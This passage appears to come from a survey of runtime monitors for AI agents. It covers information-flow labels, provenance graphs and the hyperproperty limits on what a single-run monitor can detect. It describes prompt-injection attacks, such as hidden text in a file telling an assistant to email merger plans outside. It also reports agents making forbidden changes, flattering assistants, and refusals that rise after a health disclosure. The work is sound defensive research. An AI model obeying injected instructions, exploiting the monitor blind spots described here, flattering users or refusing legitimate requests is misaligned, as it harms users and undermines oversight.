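A more serious objection is that Schneider's two-state machine violates the Local Observability Assumption, which Fernandez believes every practical enforcement mechanism satisfies. The machine's decision on an email depends on whether the agent has read a file. The assumption does hold for some widely used products. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, observes that policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar decide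 each request independently, by design. Tallam proposes wrapping such an engine in software that remembers the session and stops an agent from sending anything outside once it has read confidential content. Fernandez's proof therefore applies only to monitors without memory.

Fernandez's remedy supports this reading. It compares the mix of tools in the observed trace with a baseline from the time of authorisation, and in the experiments it detected changes between 9 and 258 steps after they began. The events contained enough information to detect these changes, but the point-wise check had discarded it. Fernandez acknowledges that the theorem might not apply to an enforcement signal with access to the baseline.

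Some such policies cannot be enforced even with memory and a baseline. For example, a rule that at least 60% of an agent's calls in a run must go to safe tools is not a safety property, because a run that falls to 50% can later return to 60%.

### Changes that produce no event

A complete, correctly ordered record of the agent's actions can still be insufficient, because other people can also change the data the agent relies on. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her photograph and form, Oma confirms the draft, and the agent prepares to mark it as ready. If Oma then edits a field and the application records the edit, the monitor can detect that the earlier checks apply to an old draft, and it rejects the action. If the edit produces no event, the trace is the same as in a run without an edit. A sound monitor would have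 to reject the action in both runs, unless it can read the draft again just before the agent acts.

Approvals become outdated in the same way. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment is made, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it does not cover the payment now due.

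In this design, a controller stores every input used in a decision, including the facts, the limits on authority and the version of the policy. If a later event in the log changes one of these, the permission lapses and the controller decides again. The controller also checks the permission immediately before the payment, and the design requires that nothing relevant can change between this check and the payment. If another estimate brings the claim back to $4,800, the old permission does not become valid again.

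A simple check of the amount at the time of payment would also have caught the $7,200, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. Storing the basis of the decision helps more in their other example. A senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to an insurer's guidelines and approves a policy, and then an inspector reports a fourth exception. A monitor that checks only for a senior approval would let the agent issue the policy, even though the underwriter never considered the fourth exception.

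Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases. Their controller identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held 14 of the resulting actions before they took effect, and compensated for one that already had. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so the results show that the controller works as specified, but not that it outperforms a competent alternative.

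The design also depends on every relevant change being logged. If a colleague learns of the new estimate by telephone and does not record it, the controller's log is the same as if the loss were still $4,800. The passage of time must also be logged as an event, because the controller can act on an expired deadline only after the expiry is in the log.

### A one-bit check on tau2-bench

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how much a very small record can reveal. It used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers, using tools that read and change a database. A written policy specifies which changes the agent may make. In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel, and the agent politely cancels it.

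Im ran 90 tasks 24 times each, for 2,160 episodes, with two OpenAI models from 2025 as agents. The smallest evaluator reduced each episode to one bit, whether the agent changed the database, and compared it with a second bit, whether the task called for a change. Other evaluators were language models that read the conversation and the tool calls. Two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict.

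In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent had made a change it should have refused to make. The one-bit check caught all 11, while the language model in the main experiment caught none. But the selection of these episodes favoured the check, because Im included an episode only if the labellers found the agent's decision wrong and the agent had made an unexpected change, which is what the check detects.

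In a broader comparison, the labellers found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, and the check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Correct and incorrect changes produce the same single bit, so no evaluator could distinguish them using this record alone. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, caught 40 of the 53.

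The check also requires knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change. Tau2-bench provides this for each case, including whether a particular customer's reservation may be cancelled. Im suggests that a company could specify the expectation for each type of request, but a single expectation for all cancellation requests would be wrong for some customers, because the policy allows only some cancellations.

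Im also tested gates, in which a language model checks the agent's proposed change against the policy before it takes effect. The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and they sometimes rejected legitimate ones. The checking model received a digest of at most the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, or only the last 8 if the digest was still too long. In one episode, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the digest omitted it, and the checking model rejected a legitimate change five times. In another, the 8-message digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Without these facts, valid and invalid requests could look the same. Im did not measure how many of the gates' errors had this cause.

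More information did not reliably correct the judgements of the language models that scored finished episodes. When the model from the main experiment received the complete conversations, it still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When Im also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the labellers considered entirely correct. The one-bit check failed 2 of those 55.

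## The case for recording where data came from

Extra detail helps a monitor only if it bears on the policy. For the office agent, the useful details are where an email's contents came from and whose request led the agent to send it. The request matters because the same email can be part of the agent's job, if the employee asked for it, or an abuse of the agent's access, if the request came from instructions hidden in a supplier's message, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

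Advocates of provenance agree that a monitor belongs between the agent and its tools, and that it needs no access to the model's internal state. The software around the model handles everything that goes in and comes out, so it can record the source of each piece. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, argue that tracking sources protects more reliably than the usual defences. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions, or filtering them out, works only some of the time, and users who must approve every action tire of the requests. A monitor with a record of which text came from outside can block that text from triggering important actions, without having to detect an attack in it.

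### How labels work

The method, *information-flow control*, attaches labels to data and works out new labels as the data move. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits the idea to Denning (1976). In Costa and colleagues' version for agents, the monitor does three things.

1. It labels each input. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and an integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The tool that fetches the data supplies the labels, either for a whole result or for individual fields.
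2. It combines labels when the agent combines data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. If any ingredient is untrusted, so is the result.
3. It checks labels before an action. The agent may send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. It may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to the action is trusted.

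Write L for a label and ⊔ for the operation that combines two labels. When the agent calls a tool with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the result gets the label

L(result) = L(call) ⊔ L(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(aₙ) ⊔ L(everything the tool may have read),

and so does anything the tool may have written. Suppose the company labels the sales file as readable by staff only.

| Step in the office run | Who may read the data | Decision |
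|---|---|---|
| the employee asks for a note to Dana | anyone | none needed |
| the agent reads `sales/q3.csv` | staff | allow |
| a shell command writes `summary.txt` | staff, because the rows came from the sales file | allow |
| the agent emails `summary.txt` to Dana | staff, and Dana is not staff | block |

If the agent instead reads the canteen menu, which anyone may see, the monitor allows the email. The labels give the two runs different traces, as the same-trace test requires.

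The integrity label deals with requests from the wrong person. Suppose a supplier's message contains hidden text telling the agent to inform every other supplier that the company is closing. No secret data would leave the company, so the emails would pass the confidentiality check. But the request came from untrusted text, so the integrity check would stop them.

All of this depends on correct labels. The label reaches `summary.txt` only if the software records that the shell command read one file and wrote the other. Costa and colleagues also treat users' messages as trusted and public by default. If an employee pastes a customer's address into a request, the monitor would let the agent mail it to anyone, unless the company chooses a stricter default.

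### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, a monitor can often follow a value from one variable to the next. But a language model reads its whole context to produce each reply, and a monitor outside the model cannot see which parts affected the reply. To be safe, the monitor has to assume that all of them did, so every reply inherits the labels of everything the model has read.

Suppose the employee now adds, "Please also tell Dana that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday." The email would contain no customer data, but the model would write it with 412 rows of customer data in its context. The email would therefore be readable by staff only, and the monitor would block it.

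Searching the email for customers' names could miss customer data, since a model can paraphrase or encode what it has read. An input can also influence an action without contributing any words to it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that hostile text may determine which tool an agent chooses even when the tool's name comes from a trusted list.

Under these rules, labels on a context can only become more restrictive. After the agent reads one supplier's message, its context is untrusted, and it cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the run. An agent that answers correspondence would reach this state after reading its first outside email.

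*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studies this problem, known as *label creep*, in a simulator that varies the number of agents, the connections between them and the tools each one has. Some features of the connections had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the loss of usefulness, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A better layout can therefore reduce the loss, but none prevented it entirely, and the paper concludes that agents also need ways to relax labels.

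Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much rules like those above interfere with legitimate tasks. They tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and travel planning, and where attackers can plant instructions in the data the agents read. The monitor refused at least one action in 287 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent completed its task in only 10 of those 287.

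One response, described by Costa and colleagues, is to estimate which messages influenced a reply and then have the model write the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply can carry a more permissive label because the model did not see the other messages when writing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much an output reveals about each source. These labels would block less, but the monitor would rely on an estimate. How finely to divide a context is also an open question. A web agent, for example, could label text by the site it came from.

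### Rules over a graph of events

Palumbo and colleagues give the monitor a graph instead of a single label. Their paper, first released in February 2026 as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, describes a program that takes an existing agent and a policy and inserts a monitor in front of the agent's actions. Each message, tool request and tool result is a node in the graph, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depended on the first. Before an action, the monitor examines every node that the action depends on, directly or indirectly.

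They write policies in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Two rules are enough to trace indirect influence:

```
Depends(y, x) :- Edge(x, y).
Depends(z, x) :- Depends(z, y), Edge(x, y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". By the first rule, y depends on x if an arrow runs from x to y. By the second, z depends on x if z depends on some y and an arrow runs from x to y. The monitor applies the second rule repeatedly, so it can follow a chain of any length.

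One of their policies forbids email to outsiders if the agent's context depends on both an untrusted source and sensitive data. They tested it, along with two policies based on security clearances, on an assistant running GPT-4.1-mini. A company file contained hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. When the only safeguard was a prompt warning it against leaks, the assistant sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of the three policies, it never sent them. It also completed a harmless task in every trial, but that task was an email to a colleague, which they allow, so the test could not reveal much about whether the policies block legitimate actions.

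This policy would not have protected the office's customers, because it is designed to prevent hijacking and can miss mistakes an agent makes without being hijacked. No untrusted text was involved when the agent decided to attach the customers' addresses, so only half of the forbidden combination was present.

The graph allows more specific rules, although it doesn't solve the problem of the model's context either, since each reply has an arrow from every message the model read. For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy that checks where each argument of a call came from. The agent may send an email after reading untrusted text if the recipient's address appears in the user's request or in another trusted source. To delete or cancel something, the user must have asked for that kind of action, and the monitor also checks the target. When a user asks the agent to delete the largest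 file, the request doesn't name the file, so the monitor finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice.

The table compares this policy with labels on the whole context. In every row, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| What the monitor checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful |
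|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Checking individual arguments cut the loss of completed tasks from about 50 percentage points to 21 and made little difference to security. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when the monitor blocked every harmful call. Excluding those, 12 of 4,745 attacks succeeded against the labels and 10 against the finer policy. All of these attacks made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call for the monitor to check.

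The finer policy permits more tasks because it accepts destinations the user chose, but this does little to protect confidential data. The employee named Dana as the recipient, so the address rule would have let the customer data through. To stop this leak, an office would still need to label the sales file, which would again block harmless emails to Dana once the agent had read it.

Rules that depend on particular facts instead of spreading labels can constrain an agent with little loss in task success. Palumbo and colleagues also translated the written policies of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, into Datalog, and compared agents on its airline tasks with and without the monitor. On the combinations of task and model where the monitor refused something, it raised the success rate from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the rest, the rate was 84.8% with or without it. Unlike the language-model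 gates that Im tested, these rules drew on specific facts, such as a customer's membership level, but somebody had to write them from the airline's policy beforehand.

### Keeping data away from the planner

Another remedy is to keep untrusted data out of the context of the model that chooses the actions. In the *dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but does not read untrusted content. A second, *quarantined* model reads the content but has no tools. The planner refers to the content by a variable name, so it can pass the content on without reading it.

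CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this pattern. According to *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), the system derives the permitted sequence of actions and data movements from the user's request. It writes this plan in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call according to where its data came from (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). In the office, the plan might be to read a supplier's message, have the quarantined model summarise it and send the summary to the employee. Hidden instructions in the message could distort the summary, but they could not add a second email to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions that redirect the program, that make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

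Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, hides data only when reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. The office planner would read the canteen menu directly, but FIDES would put the sales file in a variable. The label on the planner's context would not become more restrictive, so the planner could still tell Dana about Friday's meeting.

The agent still can't send the note the employee originally wanted. The planner could have the quarantined model summarise the quarter, but the summary would inherit the sales file's label, so the monitor would block it from going to Dana, whether it listed ten customers or gave only the total revenue. Hiding data protects the agent's unrelated work, but when the task is to release something derived from secret data, somebody has to decide what may be released.

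FIDES supports such decisions by limiting the form of the quarantined model's answer. For example, the planner can restrict the answer to "up", "down" or "flat", and the software prevents any other output. Such an answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, far too little for a customer's address. The label records the answer's type, so a policy can let these short answers leave the company while blocking free text. However, the limit applies to each answer separately, and many answers together could reveal a lot. An attacker who controls even a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether a supplier's message contains a valid approval, can also control the outcome.

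Some tasks also require the planner to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues call these tasks *data dependent*. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the planner can't choose its tools until it knows what the items are. To do such a task, the planner must inspect its variables, and it then takes on their labels.

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when its policy checks were on. With the checks off, attacks succeeded against all the planners, including FIDES, so hiding data was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. These results are compatible with the 33.2% in the table above, because Palumbo and colleagues applied FIDES's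 rules to AgentDojo's own agent, which can't keep its context clean the way the FIDES planner does.

FIDES does not cover everything an outsider could learn from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent reads the sales file and then emails Dana the canteen menu only if sales fell. The menu has its own public label, so it passes the confidentiality check, but Dana can infer from receiving it that sales fell. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action once it might have read a secret.

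*SPA* (2026) covers some of these cases by checking a complete plan before it runs. It gives each step the label

L(step) = pc ⊔ L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the step's inputs and pc is the label of whatever determined that the step would run. If a plan sends one email for every entry in a secret list, each email is secret even if its text is blank, because the number of emails reveals the length of the list. This is more thorough than labelling the inputs alone, but it also blocks more.

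### Releasing one value for one purpose

Relaxing a label can do damage if the permission is too broad. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a programming agent that reads the log of a failed test. The agent may legitimately use the log to decide which file to repair, but it should not be able to treat anything in the log as proof that somebody has approved the repair. A label that marks the whole log as either trusted or untrusted cannot distinguish between these two uses.

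Santos-Grueiro's system uses *typed releases*. A model may suggest a value from untrusted text, but ordinary trusted code checks the value and releases it for one field of one kind of action. A file path from the log can fill the path field of an edit, but not the approval field. The agent may still quote the rest of the log in a comment, using a field for data that carry no authority. If another agent later reads the comment, the system treats the text as untrusted again.

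Before an action runs, a gate checks whether each sensitive field has a permitted source, whether somebody has authorised the exact effect, and whether the action should happen at this time. The last check stops hostile text from making a permitted action run twice. All three permissions refer to the same precise description of the action, so the agent cannot get permission for one action and use it for another.

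The check on effects is necessary because some data are themselves instructions. A code repair has to depend on the untrusted log, so the system works out which files the repair would change and how, and trusted code approves or rejects that change. The trusted code can reject a repair that edits forbidden files or disables the project's automated checks, but Santos-Grueiro does not claim that it recognises every harmful change.

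In 400 test runs with programming agents, the gate let through no action that lacked the required authority. The agents safely completed 231 tasks, or 58%. Of the other runs, 73 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change was not authorised, and 35 because the change went ahead but did not solve the task. The 61 unauthorised changes are the closest measure of over-blocking, although some of them may have been blocked correctly.

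Typed releases avoid much of the spread of labels by requiring more decisions in advance. For every field that matters, somebody has to specify which sources may fill it and write code to check the value. This is manageable for file paths and dates but much harder for Dana's note, which requires judging how much a few paragraphs of prose reveal about the company's customers.

### What a refusal reveals

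Labels follow the data that tools return. When a monitor refuses a request, the tool returns nothing to label, but the agent may still learn something from the refusal. If the agent is refused access to a personnel file, for example, it may infer that the file exists and that somebody considers it sensitive. The agent could then pass this on in a message that carries no restrictive label. Chinaei argues that graphs of successful actions have the same gap, because they omit refused actions.

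Chinaei's remedy is to record refusals as events and treat later activity as possibly influenced by them. The monitor cannot tell whether a refusal affected the model, so this adds another source of false alarms. In a test of three constructed attacks, one of which relied on a refusal, the system blocked all three and a monitor with simple labels blocked none. The test demonstrates the idea, but three cases are too few to estimate how many harmless actions the system would stop.

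Vaguer refusals would reveal less but would make it harder for the agent to recover. Refusals from Palumbo and colleagues' monitor include the rule the agent broke and a suggestion for what to do instead. In their airline tests, agents still completed the task in 52 of the 68 runs in which the monitor refused something.

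## The case that one run cannot settle some policies

Provenance labels follow data through a single run, but an agent can reveal a secret without moving any of the secret data. For example, one agent reads the sales file and emails Dana the canteen menu only if sales fell. Another reads the file and emails her the menu every day, regardless of sales. On a day when sales fell, both agents take the same actions, but Dana learns nothing about sales from the second. The agents differ only in what they would have done if sales had risen, so a record of that day's actions can't show which agent produced it.

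Schneider made the same point about variables in a program. Whether information flows from x to y in one run depends partly on whether the value of y varies with x across other possible runs. A policy on information flow therefore fails the first of his three conditions, that it must be possible to check a policy on each execution alone, and no monitor in his class can enforce that policy exactly.

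He also observed that a system that satisfies such a policy can violate it once some of its possible runs are removed. Suppose an agent sometimes emails Dana the menu and sometimes doesn't, whether sales rose or fell, so Dana can't tell from an email which happened. If a monitor then blocks the email whenever sales rose, Dana can infer from any email that arrives that sales fell. Blocking runs can never break a safety property, but here it causes a leak.

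### Hyperproperties and noninterference

Clarkson and Schneider developed a theory of policies like this one in *Hyperproperties* (2009). Let T be the set of all traces a system can produce. An ordinary property is a set of traces P, and the system satisfies it if every trace in T belongs to P (T ⊆ P). A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces H, and the system satisfies it if T itself belongs to H (T ∈ H). The rule against any Send after a FileRead is an ordinary property. A requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

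The best-known hyperproperty is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. For a system whose inputs fully determine its outputs, this amounts to the following condition:

for all t and t′ in T, if t and t′ have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs.

In the office, the sales figures are the secret input, and Dana observes only her own email. Consider two short traces:

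- t₁: sales fell; `FileRead, Send(menu)`
- t₂: sales rose; `FileRead`

An agent that can produce both t₁ and t₂ violates noninterference, because only the secret differs and Dana observes different things. In a third trace, t₃, sales rose but the agent still sent the menu. An agent whose only possible traces are t₁ and t₃ complies. Both agents can produce t₁, so a monitor that receives only t₁ can't tell whether the agent violates noninterference.

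Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if at most k finite traces are enough to show any violation, whatever other traces the system can produce. Noninterference in the form above is 2-safety, because t₁ and t₂ together show a violation. The requirement on mean response time isn't k-safety for any k, because further fast runs could always bring the mean back down.

They also proved that a k-safety hyperproperty of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. In principle, a monitor can therefore still use the methods for single runs if it watches two copies of the agent with different sales figures and compares what Dana would receive from each.

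### Two agents behind one observation

*Local Allow, Global Deny* applies this theory to agents that may use information only for an authorised purpose. Its example is an assistant that arranges a team meeting. The assistant may tell colleagues which slots in the user's calendar are free, but its offers must not depend on why the others are busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot holds a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so each offer is acceptable by itself, and the assistant violates the policy only if the reason the other slot was busy influenced its choice.

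Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the policy has to concern probabilities. Given the request and the free slots, the offer must be statistically independent of the hidden reason. The paper's theorem is that no monitor that receives a single run can always decide correctly whether an agent meets this condition. For any observation, the proof constructs a safe agent and a leaking agent that could both have produced it.

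| Why the other slot is busy | Safe agent offers slot 10 | Leaking agent offers slot 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary meeting | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
| confidential interview | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |

However intelligent the monitor is, it will be wrong about the safe agent if it raises an alarm and wrong about the leaking agent if it doesn't.

The theorem has several assumptions:

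- The monitor receives the request, the authorised view of the calendar and the offer from one run, but not the hidden reason.
- It has no runs from other situations, and it doesn't know how likely the agent is to make each offer in each situation.
- The agent could be any agent that chooses at random, with any probabilities.
- The monitor must never be wrong in either direction.

The policy must also leave the agent a choice between at least two offers, since otherwise the reason has nothing to influence.

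The first assumption is stronger than the argument needs. Even if the monitor knew that the busy slot held an ordinary meeting, both agents in the table could still have offered slot 10. The theorem depends much more on the monitor's ignorance about the agent. An operator who knew that ordinary code always picks the earliest free slot could rule out a leak without examining any runs.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* also proves that a monitor that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this kind. This is nearly true by definition, because the proof treats each run as everything the agent could do. A set with one run can't contain two runs that differ, so every run counts as compliant. The argument with two agents is more informative because it compares systems that behave differently.

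In an experiment, nine language models judged ten versions of the scheduling example, three times each. When they judged one action at a time, eight of them never blocked a leaking pair, and the ninth blocked an action in 3 of its 30 trials. When they received both runs together, eight flagged the pair every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. But a harmless agent that picks between two free slots at random would also make different offers in half of all such pairs, so two runs with different offers are enough to prove a leak only if the agent is deterministic.

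Judging by their published designs, none of the six protection systems the paper surveys, including FIDES and CaMeL, compares runs. However, many policies that look beyond the current action need only the history of the current run. In another of the paper's tests, each calendar disclosure was permitted individually, but in 22 of 60 runs the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. A guard that added up the disclosures within each run prevented all of these violations.

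### How much one run can reveal

A monitor that is sometimes wrong may still be useful. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, therefore measures how well a monitor of single runs can possibly do. The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of violations that the monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it allows. Guessing scores 50%. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from violating runs. Then

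balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of traces. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no traces in common. The bound follows because if the monitor allows the traces in a set A, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and the difference in brackets can't exceed TV.

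The scheduling agents illustrate the bound. Suppose meetings and interviews are equally common. Both agents then offer slot 10 half the time, so if a monitor receives only the offer, TV is 0 and it can do no better than guessing. If it also receives the reason, TV rises to 0.4 and the best possible score is 70%. A fuller record of one run helps, but the monitor would still often be wrong, even with an exact model of how each type of agent behaves.

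Xu's main experiments concern a service that handles several customers. A customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. In a leak, the value comes from another customer's data. For each of 40 kinds of detail, Xu prepared four interchangeable values, drew two at random and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer asking. A monitor that receives only the request and the answer therefore cannot distinguish a leak from a legitimate answer, and TV is exactly 0.

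Xu then varied what the monitor received and whether its instructions included an explicit rule for comparing the values. The second run repeated the request with the other customer's data changed, so a change in the answer revealed a leak.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| one run | 50.5% | 50.4%, comparing with an imagined second run |
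| two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| one run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

The scores are averages over nine language models, except in the last row, which covers six. Asking a model to imagine the second run did not help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Xu also reproduced a real flaw in a production server and found a similar pattern. In that test, the scores were 51.0% from one run, 63.5% from two, and 92.6% from two with the rule.

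The last row of the table weakens the case for comparing runs, at least for this kind of leak. A monitor that had the customer's stored address did better with one run than another monitor did with two. The original record was insufficient because it left out a fact about the customer that the service could supply.

Xu's flattery test is closer to a case that does need a second run. An honest assistant judges a claim by whether it is true, while a flattering one agrees with whatever the user believes. Xu used only transcripts in which the answer matched the user's stated view, so both assistants would have produced the same transcript. Monitors scored 49.6% on these. They averaged 83.9% when given a second run, in which the user took the opposite view, and a rule for comparing the answers. Individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o-mini, which had done well on the address leaks,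 scored lowest, so good results on one policy may not carry over to another.

Language models also miss leaks that a single run does reveal. Xu made some leaks obvious by substituting the wrong type of value, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. When every leak was of this type, TV was 1 and a 20-line program caught them all, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was of the right type raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. A monitor's poor performance therefore doesn't prove that its record is insufficient.

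### Repeated runs and harmless differences

An assistant may word the same answer differently each time, so a monitor that blocks whenever two runs differ would block harmless answers too. Xu tested monitors that compared only the requested value over k runs, drawing the other customer's data afresh from four possibilities for each run. A leak escapes only if all k draws are the same, which has probability 4^(1−k). The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four. The monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%, matching the prediction within sampling error.

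Four runs are enough in this case because a leak always puts the other customer's value in the answer. If a secret only makes some answers more or less likely, the comparison takes many more runs, and the number needed to detect a change of ε in a probability grows in proportion to 1/ε². If every answer remains possible with either value of the secret, no finite number of runs can show a violation with certainty.

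Someone also has to decide which differences between runs count. Xu calls this choice a *projection* and tested two projections on answers that could leak information through either the requested value or a detail mentioned in passing.

| What the monitor compares | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught in the other detail | Clean answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| the requested value only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
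| anything in the answer | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A simple model explains the trade-off. Suppose an answer has m parts, a leak is equally likely to affect any of them, and each part varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. A monitor that compares s of the parts has a balanced accuracy of

½[1 + (s/m)(1 − q)^s].

With ten parts and q = 0.1, a monitor that compares all of them catches every leak but blocks 65% of clean answers. Its balanced accuracy is 67%, and no smaller selection of parts does better. If q falls to 0.01, the same monitor blocks about 10% of clean answers and its balanced accuracy rises to 95%. Reducing harmless variation, for instance by comparing facts instead of wording, therefore helps more than carefully choosing which parts to compare. The model assumes that the parts vary independently, but real sentences often don't.

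*Local Allow, Global Deny* reports a problem with one of its own projections. Its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task varied only the hidden reason, and the first analysis found a statistically significant leak. Reading the outputs showed that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. The software had counted an incidental difference in wording. With the comparison restricted to what the policy covered, the audit found no leak in 80 episodes, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

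### A health note and a refusal

Suppose a company's support agent can read customers' files, some of which contain a note about the customer's health. Under the company's policy, the note must not affect whether the agent refuses a request. On a certain mix of requests, the agent refuses about 50 times in 100 runs without the note and about 70 times in 100 runs with it. No one can tell from the record of a single refusal whether it is one of the extra 20.

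The company can detect the effect by running the same mix of requests with and without the note. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large (80% power). With independent runs, the usual formula gives the number needed for each version:

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93.

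The 0.6 is the average of the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The company needs about 186 runs in all, and would need far more to detect a smaller effect.

| Refusals without the note | Refusals with the note | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |

Past logs are a poor substitute for these runs, because customers with health notes may make different requests from other customers. The company has to repeat the same requests and change only the note. It also has to do this in a test environment, so that the agent doesn't issue every refund twice.

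*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind using AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks for agents, each with a harmless counterpart. Each model attempted the full set twice, first with a short description of the user's job and hobbies before every task, then with the same description followed by "I have a mental health condition." On the harmless tasks, the added sentence raised Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate from 38.1% to 46.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 27.8% to 32.4%. Refusal rates rose for most models, but the effects were modest, and not all of them remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. By the formula above, detecting the change in Opus would take about 610 independent runs per condition. Using the same tasks in both conditions, as Yildirim did, reduces that number by an amount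 that depends on how consistently the model treats each task.

The experiment also shows why the runs being compared must differ only in the note. Opus refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no personal description. Sentences about a job and hobbies raised that rate by 10 percentage points, and adding the disclosure raised it to 46.0%. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute the whole 18-point increase to the disclosure.

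The company can't make 186 runs before each decision, so it can compare refusal rates only to audit the agent as a whole. If the audit shows an effect, the company can withdraw the agent or have a person review its refusals, but it still won't know which customers the agent would otherwise have helped.

### Stricter rules and knowledge of the system

An organisation may be able to avoid comparing runs by enforcing a different rule. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy that implies its absence. The support company could have its software remove health notes before the model receives a request, and have a monitor check that no note has got through, which is a safety property of single runs. If the note was the only source of the health information, that information can't affect refusals. The drawback is that the agent also can't use the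 note for anything else, such as arranging a visit for a customer who can't climb stairs.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* suggests a less restrictive version, in which a separate run uses only authorised information and produces only the restricted output. For the support company, one run without the note could decide whether to accept the request, and another with the note could arrange the visit. This requires an additional run but no statistics.

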